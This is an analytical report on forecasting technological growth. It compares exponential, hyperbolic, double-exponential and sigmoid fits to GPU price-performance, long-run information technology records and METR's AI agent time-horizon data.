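AMD launched a comparable card, the RX 9060 XT, for $299 in June 2025. Its rated speed was 25.6 trillion operations per second, or 86 trillion per $1,000. Speed per dollar had risen about 8% in two years, before allowing for inflation, compared with 93% on the slower path and more than 600% on the fastest. To return to even the slower path in November 2026, a $299 card would need a speed of about 75 trillion operations per second. To be on the fastest path, it would need about 750 trillion.

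Nvidia's most expensive consumer cards show the same pattern. The RTX 5090 of January 2025 performs 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second and cost $1,999 at launch, so it offers about 2% more per dollar than the RTX 4090. The gain is also about 2% for 8-bit operations. Yet Nvidia's headline figure for AI performance doubled per dollar, because it rose from 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second to 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second. A plot of headline figures would show computing close to the exponential path, but nearly all of the gain would come from using shorter numbers.

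Launch prices of consumer cards are a narrow test because they leave out memory and AI companies mostly buy other chips. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* pointed out that Nvidia's next generation of data-centre chips was about 2.5 times as fast as the last for little extra manufacturing cost, though buyers benefit only if Nvidia passes the saving on. However, the post used the same kinds of consumer cards for its own trend, and other records of component prices had already shown a slowdown. Blok, in *Trends in Computing (2011)*, kept collecting such prices until 2021 and reported a dramatic slowdown by then.

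The forecast runs to 2030, and a new kind of chip could still change the outcome. Starting from the RX 9060 XT, a 1,000-fold gain by mid-2030 would require price-performance to double every six months. The 10-fold gain that the post described as too cautious would require a doubling every 1.6 years, about the average rate since 1940.

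## Six information technology records tested against the exponential

Kurzweil drew a double exponential through data on a century of computing machines without checking whether another curve fitted better. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) compared alternative curves for six records of storage, bandwidth and computing speed. They rejected a single exponential in all six cases but couldn't tell which accelerating curve should replace it.

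### The six records

The data came from a 2006 article by Koh and Magee, who measured what a technology does for its user instead of what it is made of. A punch card and an optical disk can then go on the same plot. Each of three functions has one absolute measure and one measure per unit cost:

| Function | Absolute measure | Measure per unit cost | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Megabits per cubic centimetre | Megabits per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
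| Transport | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, per kilometre and dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Computing | Million instructions per second | Million instructions per second, per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

Prices are in 2004 dollars, and five of the six records start in the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues left out one supercomputer from 2001 after Magee confirmed that its published figures were wrong.

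The six records are not independent tests, because the same machine can appear in both computing series, and likewise for storage and transport. The computing data also overlap with those in the previous section. AI Impacts' *Computing hardware performance data collections* lists both Koh and Magee's data and Nordhaus's as extensions of Moravec's, so their shared acceleration is not very surprising.

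### Keeping only the record-breakers

Nagy and colleagues followed Koh and Magee in keeping an observation only if it beat every earlier one. This is practical because nobody has a full list of the storage devices sold since the nineteenth century, but the best device of each period is fairly easy to find.

The drawback is that a series of records can never fall. A stall appears as a gap rather than as flat points, or not at all if it comes at the end of the data. Muehlhauser and Rieber describe how hard drive prices rose after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011, then stayed comparatively flat. A series of records would leave out most of those years. Fast periods supply more points than slow ones, so a fit that weights every point equally is biased towards the fast periods.

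Selecting records probably didn't create the acceleration by itself, though. The best machine does tend to be further above the trend when there are more to choose from, as in the previous section's example, but each tenfold increase in their number adds less than the last. Going from 10 machines to 100 adds about one standard deviation of the scatter between machines, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.7. Steady growth in the number of machines therefore bends the curve of records slightly downwards. The number would have to surge partway through to bend it upwards, which may have happened in computing after the Second World War.

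Selecting only record-setting machines also makes the errors correlated. If one machine is far above the trend, every later record has to beat it, so the next few records will probably be above the trend too.

### From a straight line to a family of curves

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure:

ln y = α + βt + ε

Here ε is the random error. Ordinary regression assumes that the trend is straight and that the errors are independent, have the same variance throughout, and follow a bell curve. Nagy and colleagues examined the residuals and found that the first two assumptions failed, so they dropped those and kept the others.

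To let the trend bend, they used a family of transformations that the statisticians Box and Cox introduced in 1964:

f(y) = (y^λ − 1)/λ, or ln y when λ = 0

The aim is to find the λ that makes the transformed data fall on a straight line. Setting λ = 1 leaves the data on an ordinary scale, apart from a shift, λ = 0 puts them on a log scale, and λ = −1 gives the plot of 1/Y that Nielsen uses. The formula changes smoothly as λ passes through zero, so exponential growth is one case in a continuous range of growth shapes rather than a separate hypothesis.

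Setting f(y) equal to the straight line α + βt and solving for ln y gives the curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted:

ln y = (1/λ)·ln(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε

Differentiating it gives a growth rate of β·y^(−λ), which is the growth equation from the start of the report with s = β and B = −λ. A negative λ means hyperbolic growth, and a positive λ means that the growth rate falls as the quantity gets larger. Measuring the errors on a log scale also keeps the smallest and oldest values from dominating the fit, as they do in Nielsen's plot.

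The method is not biased toward finding acceleration. *Sub-exponential Growth Dynamics in Complex Systems* (2025) applies the same transformation to the spread of new Japanese words and names, where λ is typically about 0.5. At that value, use of a word grows roughly with the square of time, which is much slower than exponential growth.

### Errors that persist

For the errors, Nagy and colleagues assumed that the correlation between two of them decays with the time between the observations:

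correlation = e^(−|t − t′|/ρ)

Errors ρ years apart have a correlation of 0.37, and errors much further apart are practically uncorrelated. This shape of decay was chosen over three others because it made the data most probable.

Ignoring this correlation makes a fit look more certain than it is. With 30 observations three years apart and ρ equal to 4.3 years, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the true variance of the fitted slope is about 2.6 times the ordinary regression estimate. The 30 observations are worth only 11 or 12 independent ones, and a slope that seems to be 2.5 standard errors from zero is really about 1.6 away. For a bend in the trend, the true variance is about 2.3 times the estimate. A few good decades in a row can easily look like a bend, and ordinary regression treats each observation in them as independent evidence.

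Allowing for correlation gives isolated early points more influence relative to crowded recent ones. With the same ρ, two observations one year apart together count as only about 1.1 independent observations, while a nineteenth-century device with no neighbours within thirty years still counts as a full one. The method also assumes equal variance, treating a punch card as just as well measured as a modern disk, which further increases the influence of the oldest data. Nagy and colleagues didn't report what happens when those points are deleted.

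### Six negative values of λ

In all six records, the approximate 95% confidence interval for λ lay entirely below zero. On this family of curves, then, growth was hyperbolic every time, with a singularity date of

t = −(α + 1/λ)/β

which is the moment when 1 + λ(α + βt) reaches zero. The doubling time falls in a straight line until then, by 0.693 × |λ| years per year.

Even when λ is fairly certain to be negative, the date of the singularity can be almost unknown. Suppose the doubling time today is 1.5 years and λ is −0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to −0.04. The doubling time then falls by about 25 days a year and reaches zero in 22 years. At the ends of the interval, it reaches zero in 14 years and 54 years. If the interval extended to −0.01, it would still exclude zero, but the later date would be more than 200 years away. Nagy and colleagues estimated a date for each record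 but considered the uncertainties "much too large to enable any meaningful timing of these singularities".

### Four curves compared

A negative λ shows only that a hyperbola fits better than an exponential, and other accelerating curves might fit just as well. Nagy and colleagues therefore also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential, and a two-piece exponential whose growth rate changes once, at a breakpoint τ:

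ln y = α + βt + γ·(t − τ) after τ, and α + βt before it

The number γ is the change in the growth rate at the breakpoint. The two pieces have to meet there, so the level of the technology can't jump.

The two common information criteria penalise extra parameters in slightly different ways:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k·ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter improves the AIC score only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. Under BIC the factor is the square root of n, or about 5.5 for 30 observations. Nagy and colleagues got similar results from both and preferred BIC because it is stricter.

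| Curve | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Rejected in favour of the hyperbola and the two-piece exponential, in all six records |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | Better BIC than the hyperbola in five records, the exception being kilobits per second |
| Hyperbola | 5 | Better BIC than the double exponential in four records |
| Double exponential | 5 | Third overall |

(Each count includes two parameters for the errors, their variance and ρ.)

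This ranking supports rejecting the exponential but little else. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences in BIC much too small to decide between the other curves, which stay close together over the period with data and then "diverge wildly". They also thought the double exponential might forecast best, even though it ranked third.

### When the data choose the breakpoint

The investor Steve Jurvetson warned Nagy and colleagues that people can tell any story they like by choosing where the segments start and end. The team therefore used the fitting procedure to set the breakpoint, which removes the analyst's bias but creates a statistical problem.

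A likelihood-ratio test compared the two-piece curve with the plain exponential. The test doubles the gain in ln L and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gain that large. The two-piece curve has two extra parameters, γ and τ, so the usual 5% threshold is a gain of 3.0 in ln L, which means that the extra parameters make the data 20 times as probable. The gain was statistically significant for all six records.

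If growth was exponential all along, γ is zero and τ has no meaning, because every breakpoint gives the same straight line. The usual threshold wrongly assumes that both parameters are meaningful even in that case. The fitting procedure will still search for and select the date at which the random errors look most like a bend. The ordinary p-value, the chance of so large a gain if there was no break, doesn't fully account for that search, so it is too small.

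The rate of false breaks depends on how the test counts the breakpoint, τ. Suppose the observations are evenly spaced with independent errors, and the search covers the middle 80% of the record. If the analyst tests the best-fitting date as though it had been chosen in advance, a test at the 5% level will report a false break about 20% of the time. Nagy and colleagues counted τ as a second parameter, which lowers the rate to about 7%. At the 0.1% level, the true rate is about 0.14%. Correcting for this could overturn a borderline result but probably not a clear one, and the separate test on λ doesn't involve a breakpoint, so the rejection of the plain exponential seems fairly solid.

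The number of breakpoints is another matter. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) fits chains of exponentials to counts of scientific publications, and their BIC scores change with the number of segments:

| Segments | BIC |
|---|---|
| 1 | −420 |
| 2 | −415 |
| 3 | −1,157 |
| 4 | −1,175 |
| 5 | −1,197 |

Adding only a second segment did not improve the score, so an analysis that stopped at two would have concluded that growth never changed. Adding a third did improve the score, as did each segment after that. The scores are based on mean squared error, which ignores correlation between neighbouring years, so a long run of good years can be enough to make an extra segment improve the score.

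Nagy and colleagues had the same worry about their own two-piece curve. If the growth rate has changed once, they asked, "how do we know that new trends will not occur in the future?" So they expected the curve to forecast poorly, and unlike Nordhaus they didn't treat its breakpoints as technological revolutions. This is a fair objection to assuming that the latest growth rate will last, but it's no reason to expect a hyperbola, because the next change could be a slowdown.

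### Is growth still accelerating?

Among the curves that the tests did not reject, the hyperbola and the double exponential imply that progress is still speeding up, while the two-piece exponential implies that it sped up only once, possibly many decades ago. So one can reject a constant growth rate for the whole period since the nineteenth century without having any evidence that growth is accelerating today.

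Three of the researchers went further in *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011), where they argued that hyperbolic scenarios are "possible, plausible, and should be taken seriously". Like Johansen and Sornette, they read a singularity date as a sign of a coming change of regime. They complained that Kurzweil and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had dismissed hyperbolas only because nothing can become infinite.

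That complaint is reasonable, but they also wrote that once we detect a hyperbolic trend, we know it isn't sustainable. Their statistics had shown only that the data departed from a single exponential, not that the trend was hyperbolic.

### A possible reason for the curve

The 2011 study includes a theory of why performance might follow the Box-Cox family. Each innovation has many requirements, and the innovation is complete only when the last of them is. The date of completion is therefore the latest of many random dates. There is a general result about such maxima: if the requirements are numerous and mostly independent, the probability F(t) that all of them are complete by time t nearly always approaches

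F(t) = exp(−(1 + λ(α + βt))^(−1/λ))

The next step links probability to cost. For independent technologies, the probability that all are complete is the product of their separate probabilities. Nagy and colleagues assume that the technologies' costs add up. Only a logarithm turns products into sums, so the unit cost must be proportional to −ln F(t). Performance is one over cost, so substituting F(t) gives exactly the curve they fitted.

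The sign of λ depends on how long individual requirements can take. If each one has a fixed chance of being met every year, there is no latest possible date, λ is zero, and performance grows exponentially. If very long delays are common, λ is positive and growth is slower. λ is negative only if there is a final date, the singularity, by which every requirement is certain to be met.

The theory shows how one mechanism could produce all three kinds of growth, but it doesn't predict which one will occur, so the negative λ has to come from the data. The theory also produces a hyperbola only if every requirement of every future computer has a common deadline, which seems an odd assumption.

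### Backtests on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues called fits within the sample "unreliable", even with a penalty for extra parameters, and said they were already testing forecasts on data outside the sample. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues published the results two years later in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), which compares six formulas for the cost of a technology, using 62 records ranging from transistors and solar panels to beer. Each record covers 10 to 39 years.

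| Formula | Cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Total production so far |
| Lagged Wright | Total production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Production this year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Production this year and total production before it |
| Nordhaus | Time and total production so far |

"Moore" here means that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. MIT News described it as a law in which "rates of improvement will increase exponentially over time", which would make the improvement double exponential.

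For every year in a record, Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to the earlier data and forecast the costs of all later years. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the actual cost. Five of the formulas produced 37,745 errors in total, about 7,500 each. Because the errors overlap heavily, the statistical model again included correlations that decay with time.

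The sixth formula, Nordhaus's, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was removed from the comparison. Its poor forecasts were taken as a sign of overfitting. The formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which also has an extra parameter, forecast less accurately than Wright's over long horizons. Wright's formula forecast best, and Moore's was close behind.

The square root of the typical logarithmic error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 with each additional year of forecast length. A typical ten-year forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, a twenty-year forecast by a factor of 2.9 and a thirty-year forecast by a factor of 7. For electricity from home solar panels, Moore's formula, applied to data up to 2009, gave a forecast of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

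Wright's and Moore's formulas forecast almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is total production, and x grows as e^(gt), then cost falls as e^(−wgt). This is Moore's formula with a rate of w·g, and the rates measured in the 62 records agree closely with that product. If production's growth rate rose or fell, Wright's formula implies that progress would speed up or slow down too, while Moore's implies no change.

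None of the six formulas is a hyperbola or a double exponential in time, so these backtests did not show which of the 2011 curves forecasts best. They do suggest caution about the accelerating curves, which also need one more parameter than Moore's formula.

The 2013 study also found that information technologies improve faster than other technologies but follow the same kind of curve, which seems to conflict with the superexponential growth reported in 2011. The length of the records may explain much of the difference. For example, suppose a hyperbola with λ = −0.1 has an initial doubling time of 3 years. Over the next 20 years, the doubling time falls to 1.6 years and performance rises almost 500-fold. On a log scale, the straight line joining the endpoints is never more than about 60% above the curve. A bend that small is easy to miss in a noisy 20-year record.

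Later forecasting work has mostly kept the constant average rate and improved the treatment of errors. The 2013 backtests started each forecast from a fitted trend line, so if the latest cost was far above the line, the forecast for the next year began with a sudden drop. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead used a random walk, in which each year's cost is last year's cost plus an average improvement and a random shock. Each shock carries forward, as in Roodman's model of world output, and neighbouring shocks can be correlated. They derived a formula for how forecast errors should spread with time, and backtests on 53 technologies agreed well with it. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews about a decade of such models.

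### Newer data on storage and computing

Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's figures for computing per dollar to 2014, using prices and speeds from hardware websites. They described the recent trend as still exponential. That fits a two-piece exponential, which grows at a constant rate after its breakpoint, but a few extra years of data can't rule out a mild acceleration.

Several records of computer memory slowed down instead. The capacity of DRAM chips, the main working memory of most computers, used to quadruple every three years, or double every 1.5 years. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. The price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. The storage technologies in the 2011 study include neither type of memory, but they do include hard drives, whose progress per dollar stalled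 after the floods.

None of the accelerating curves in the 2011 study can fit a record whose growth first speeds up and then slows down. The growth rate rises throughout in a Box-Cox curve with a negative λ and in a double exponential. A two-piece exponential has only one breakpoint, so it can't represent both an early acceleration and a later slowdown. If the slowdown in storage lasts, adding the new data would probably move λ towards zero, and the fit could then look exponential even though the growth rate had changed at least twice.

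Record-only data make such a slowdown harder to see, but researchers still use them. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) defines long-term progress as the trend of record-breaking points and models it as exponential, with a constant rate for each technology. It cites Nordhaus's 2007 history of computing as part of its evidence for constant rates, although Nordhaus found a break in the 1940s.

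## METR's time horizons for AI agents

Unlike the technologies in the last section, which had natural units such as megabits per dollar, AI capability has no natural unit, so whether it grows exponentially depends partly on how one measures it. METR, a research nonprofit, expresses capability as a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given probability. Its plot covers about seven years and a few dozen AI models, and people have fitted exponentials, hyperbolas and S-curves to it.

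### From success and failure to a time horizon

METR tests AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them run code and work through a task in many steps. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled professional, not the AI. It pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or relies on an estimate if it has no usable times.

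Each agent attempts each task several times. METR then assumes that the agent's odds of success depend on the length t of the task:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Here p is the probability of success, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's results most probable, giving less weight to tasks that are similar to many others in the suite. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

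For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. The formula gives 82% success on one-hour tasks, 95% on five-minute tasks, and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The tasks are tidier than most real work, and the human testers start without background knowledge, much like new hires, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent can do any job that takes a person 12 hours.

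In the second step, METR fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. It includes only models that set a new record when they came out, so this series, like the records of storage and bandwidth, can't fall. The first step doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth.

### Seven months, four months or three

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted those data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

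In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It also raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the doubling times changed as follows:

| Models released | Old suite (days) | New suite (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

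The first row includes some old results because METR kept its earlier estimates for models from before 2023. A doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, and one of 89 days means 17-fold growth.

Later starting dates give faster growth estimates on both suites. Growth may have accelerated continuously, or it may have sped up once, around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem before answering. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, already put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent pace to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model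 learns from trial and error, and argued that they couldn't keep scaling it so fast once it took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

The growth rate also depends on the success rate chosen. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 a year later, the 50% horizon rose from about one hour to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon rose from about 15 minutes to 70 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled roughly every three months, and the 80% horizon roughly every five. The 80% horizon alone would have given much less reason to suspect acceleration.

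METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the task suite "nearly saturated" because few tasks were left that the best models couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to its plot in April and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It didn't update the plot again until November.

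### AI 2027 and infinite time horizons

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates programming and then AI research. One of their forecasting models extended METR's trend. In its superexponential version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes T months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take T + 0.9T + 0.81T + ... = 10T months. This is hyperbolic growth with B of about 0.15. If the first doubling takes four months, the singularity is 40 months away.

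The main argument given for this curve was based on skills rather than past data. Going from one-day to two-day tasks might require new abilities, such as keeping a plan on course, but going from one-year to two-year projects probably requires few. People seem able to work on projects of any length, so an AI that matched them would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

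The pseudonymous blogger titotal argued in June 2025 that neither the historical record nor these arguments gave much support for the model's curve. Titotal also showed that, because of the fixed 10% reduction, the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start. If the target is a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, and the first doubling takes four months, the superexponential takes 22 months starting from one hour and 35 months starting from one second. A 3,600-fold difference in starting ability therefore delays the result by only 13 months, compared with almost four years under exponential growth with four-month doublings.

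*AI 2027* was revised to correct some errors, but it still gave superexponential growth substantial weight. It treated the curve as a judgement about the future of AI, not as something a few years of data could establish. This is a fair reply to the criticism that the curve wasn't fitted to data, but it leaves the 10% figure without much support, and the date of the singularity depends on that figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the singularity would be 80 months away instead of 40.

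A commenter in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the superexponential line on an *AI 2027* graph reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. At the time, GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. Opus 4.6, released a little after the end of the year, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so the line was more than three times too high. The original seven-month trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have given about 50 minutes. This comparison tests only one line on one graph, and it doesn't rule out a milder acceleration.

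The argument from human ability also has a problem, because METR's own testers failed more often on longer tasks and so didn't have infinite horizons. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, uses METR's data to estimate that the testers would succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks and 3% of one-month tasks. METR has played down these figures because the testers had little incentive to persist with long tasks. Still, people's success rates probably do decline with task length, in which case even an AI as good as a person would have a finite 50% horizon.

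The post proposes a different measure, the length of task up to which an AI is more reliable than the testers. Write the logarithm of the odds of success as a − β·ln t for both. The two lines cross where

ln t = (a_AI − a_human)/(β_AI − β_human)

As the AI's β falls to the human level, the denominator goes to zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. The AI is then more reliable than humans at every task length, but no physical quantity becomes infinite. The 50% horizon h satisfies ln h = a/β, so it becomes infinite only if β itself reaches zero, which would mean that longer tasks were no harder than shorter ones.

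For the new measure, an information criterion gave the hyperbola 99% of the weight and the exponential 1%. For the ordinary 50% horizon, the exponential got 55% and the hyperbola 45%, so the data barely favored either. The post left out the oldest models and described its results as sensitive to such choices. It projected that AI would overtake the testers at all task lengths around September 2026, but an addendum noted that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had already more or less matched the testers' β. So a singularity can be quite realistic for one measure of AI without implying much about another measure from the same tests.

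### Four curves and no preferred date

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss fits the raw successes and failures directly instead of first reducing each AI model to a single horizon. He uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are tasks. Longer tasks are harder on average, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, which METR's formula doesn't account for.

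Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic gives superexponential growth without a singularity date, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. To compare them, Moss used a score for how well each predicts results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, which Moss considered too little to choose between them. The forecasts for 50% success differ far more:

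| Ability over time | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | |

The 125-year threshold comes from a later model by the *AI 2027* team, where it marks the automation of coding. Each interval is calculated on the assumption that its curve has the right shape, and all of them are too narrow because the analysis treats the times humans take on the tasks as exact.

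A time horizon must double 10.6 times to grow from one month to 125 years. This takes 46 months on the straight line, an average of 4.4 months per doubling, and 25 months on the quadratic, an average of 2.4. The two projections differ by ten months on when the horizon reaches one month and by two and a half years on when it reaches 125 years. Given the evidence so far, the choice between them depends mostly on prior beliefs.

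Moss also fitted a curve with a singularity, using a Bayesian analysis. This kind of analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. The updated distribution for the singularity date was practically the same as the prior, so the data contained almost no information about the date, and the result mainly reflects the starting assumption.

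A METR researcher replied that Moss's main analysis left out models from before 2023, and guessed that the best curves over the whole record would be a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law. When Moss included the older models, the curves' scores were within about three points of each other, but the older models introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. Moss had considered a two-piece line with a breakpoint near o1 but didn't fit one. Such a line is the simplest alternative to continuous acceleration, and Nagy and colleagues' results for older technologies suggest that it would have fit well.

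Moss also estimated that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too high, because the hardest tasks of a given length pull the success rate down. But Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

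### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

At about the same time, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth might be about to stop. They fitted a sigmoid, a type of S-curve, to 15 record-setting models. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

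A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, the record-setting models on either side of the inflection date, so the implied ceiling is about 200 minutes. The last model in the fit, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, already had a time horizon of 173 minutes.

METR had already published an estimate above the sigmoid's ceiling of 200 minutes before the paper came out. In December 2025 it added Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 289 minutes, though the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes still allowed for a ceiling of 200. Opus 4.6 is much stronger evidence against the sigmoid. Its estimate was about 720 minutes, and the bottom of its interval, 318 minutes, is well above the ceiling. The new task suite raised some estimates, including GPT-5's by 55%, but raising the ceiling by 55% would bring it to only about 310 minutes,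 still below Opus 4.6's interval.

The seven-month exponential's forecast was also much too low. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it predicted a time horizon of less than four hours for February 2026, compared with the 12 hours measured. The sigmoid, unlike the exponential, predicted almost no further growth.

The fit was close partly because Ge and colleagues fitted the raw minutes instead of their logarithms, so an error of a few minutes hardly shows. For example, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 200 minutes and the reported inflection, drawn through the last point, gives the first version of GPT-4 a horizon of about one second, while METR had measured 5.4 minutes.

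Ge and colleagues' second model treats capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can grow roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point. Kurzweil also describes exponential growth as a succession of S-curves, but he expects it to continue, whereas in this model it ends unless there is another breakthrough. The fit put the inflection point for the underlying models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026, and its forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026.

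Opus 4.6 therefore provides less evidence about the second model. The results of November 2026 are a better test, and they don't show a plateau. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Ge and colleagues presented their forecast as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction, and asked others to check it against new data.

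### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

The failed sigmoid doesn't mean that there is no ceiling. Suppose a time horizon follows a logistic curve, the usual sigmoid, with ceiling K. Early on it follows an exponential, E, and from then on

h = E/(1 + E/K)

The curve therefore falls short of the exponential by exactly the fraction h/K, which is 1% at 1% of the ceiling and 10% at 10% of the ceiling. Even at the inflection, where h is half of K, the curve is below the exponential by only a factor of two. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so a ceiling is hard to detect until the curve has reached its inflection.

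The forecast depends heavily on the ceiling, K. If the horizon doubles every four months at first, each tenfold increase in K delays the inflection by 13 months. With ceilings of 100 hours and 100,000 hours, the two curves differ by about 1% when the horizon is one hour, but their inflections are more than three years apart.

This also weakens METR's reason for rejecting a logistic curve, which is that growth shows no sign of slowing. That is good evidence against a ceiling near present levels, but not against one a hundred times higher. More importantly, as METR itself notes, when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in them can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

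### Tasks between two and 30 minutes

All these curves assume that each doubling of the time horizon represents the same increase in task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible, non-decreasing curve.

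The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is not much harder for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A flat stretch can bend the trend even if the pace of AI progress doesn't change. Suppose ability rises steadily and the time horizon doubles every six months over most of the range. If difficulty rises only a quarter as fast with task length between two and 30 minutes, the horizon doubles every month and a half there. It crosses that stretch in about six months instead of two years, then returns to its old pace. A forecaster who stopped collecting data near 30 minutes would see superexponential growth.

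The record-setting models went through this range between roughly 2023 and 2024, shortly before the supposed acceleration, but Nguyen and Fithian's results don't support the flat stretch as an explanation for it. They found that METR's published horizons match their own estimates of ability almost perfectly, after a change of units. METR's straight-line formula smooths over the flat stretch, so its plot shows something closer to general ability than to human time. The flat stretch mainly distorts what a horizon of, say, ten minutes means, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential trend.

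Longer tasks are a bigger concern for forecasting. The suite covers tasks of up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If it rises more slowly, the horizon could shoot up while ability grows steadily, roughly as *AI 2027* predicted. If it rises faster, the horizon could stall. Extending the horizon to 125 years therefore means extrapolating two curves, one for AI ability and one for how difficulty depends on length, and there is no data for the second in that range.

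### Errors that bend the trend

Most errors in METR's data have little effect on the estimated growth rate. If every task takes humans twice as long as METR estimates, every time horizon doubles, and the trend line moves up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, confirms this by carrying the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans through the calculation. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible problem, that METR's stronger testers may have taken on the harder tasks.

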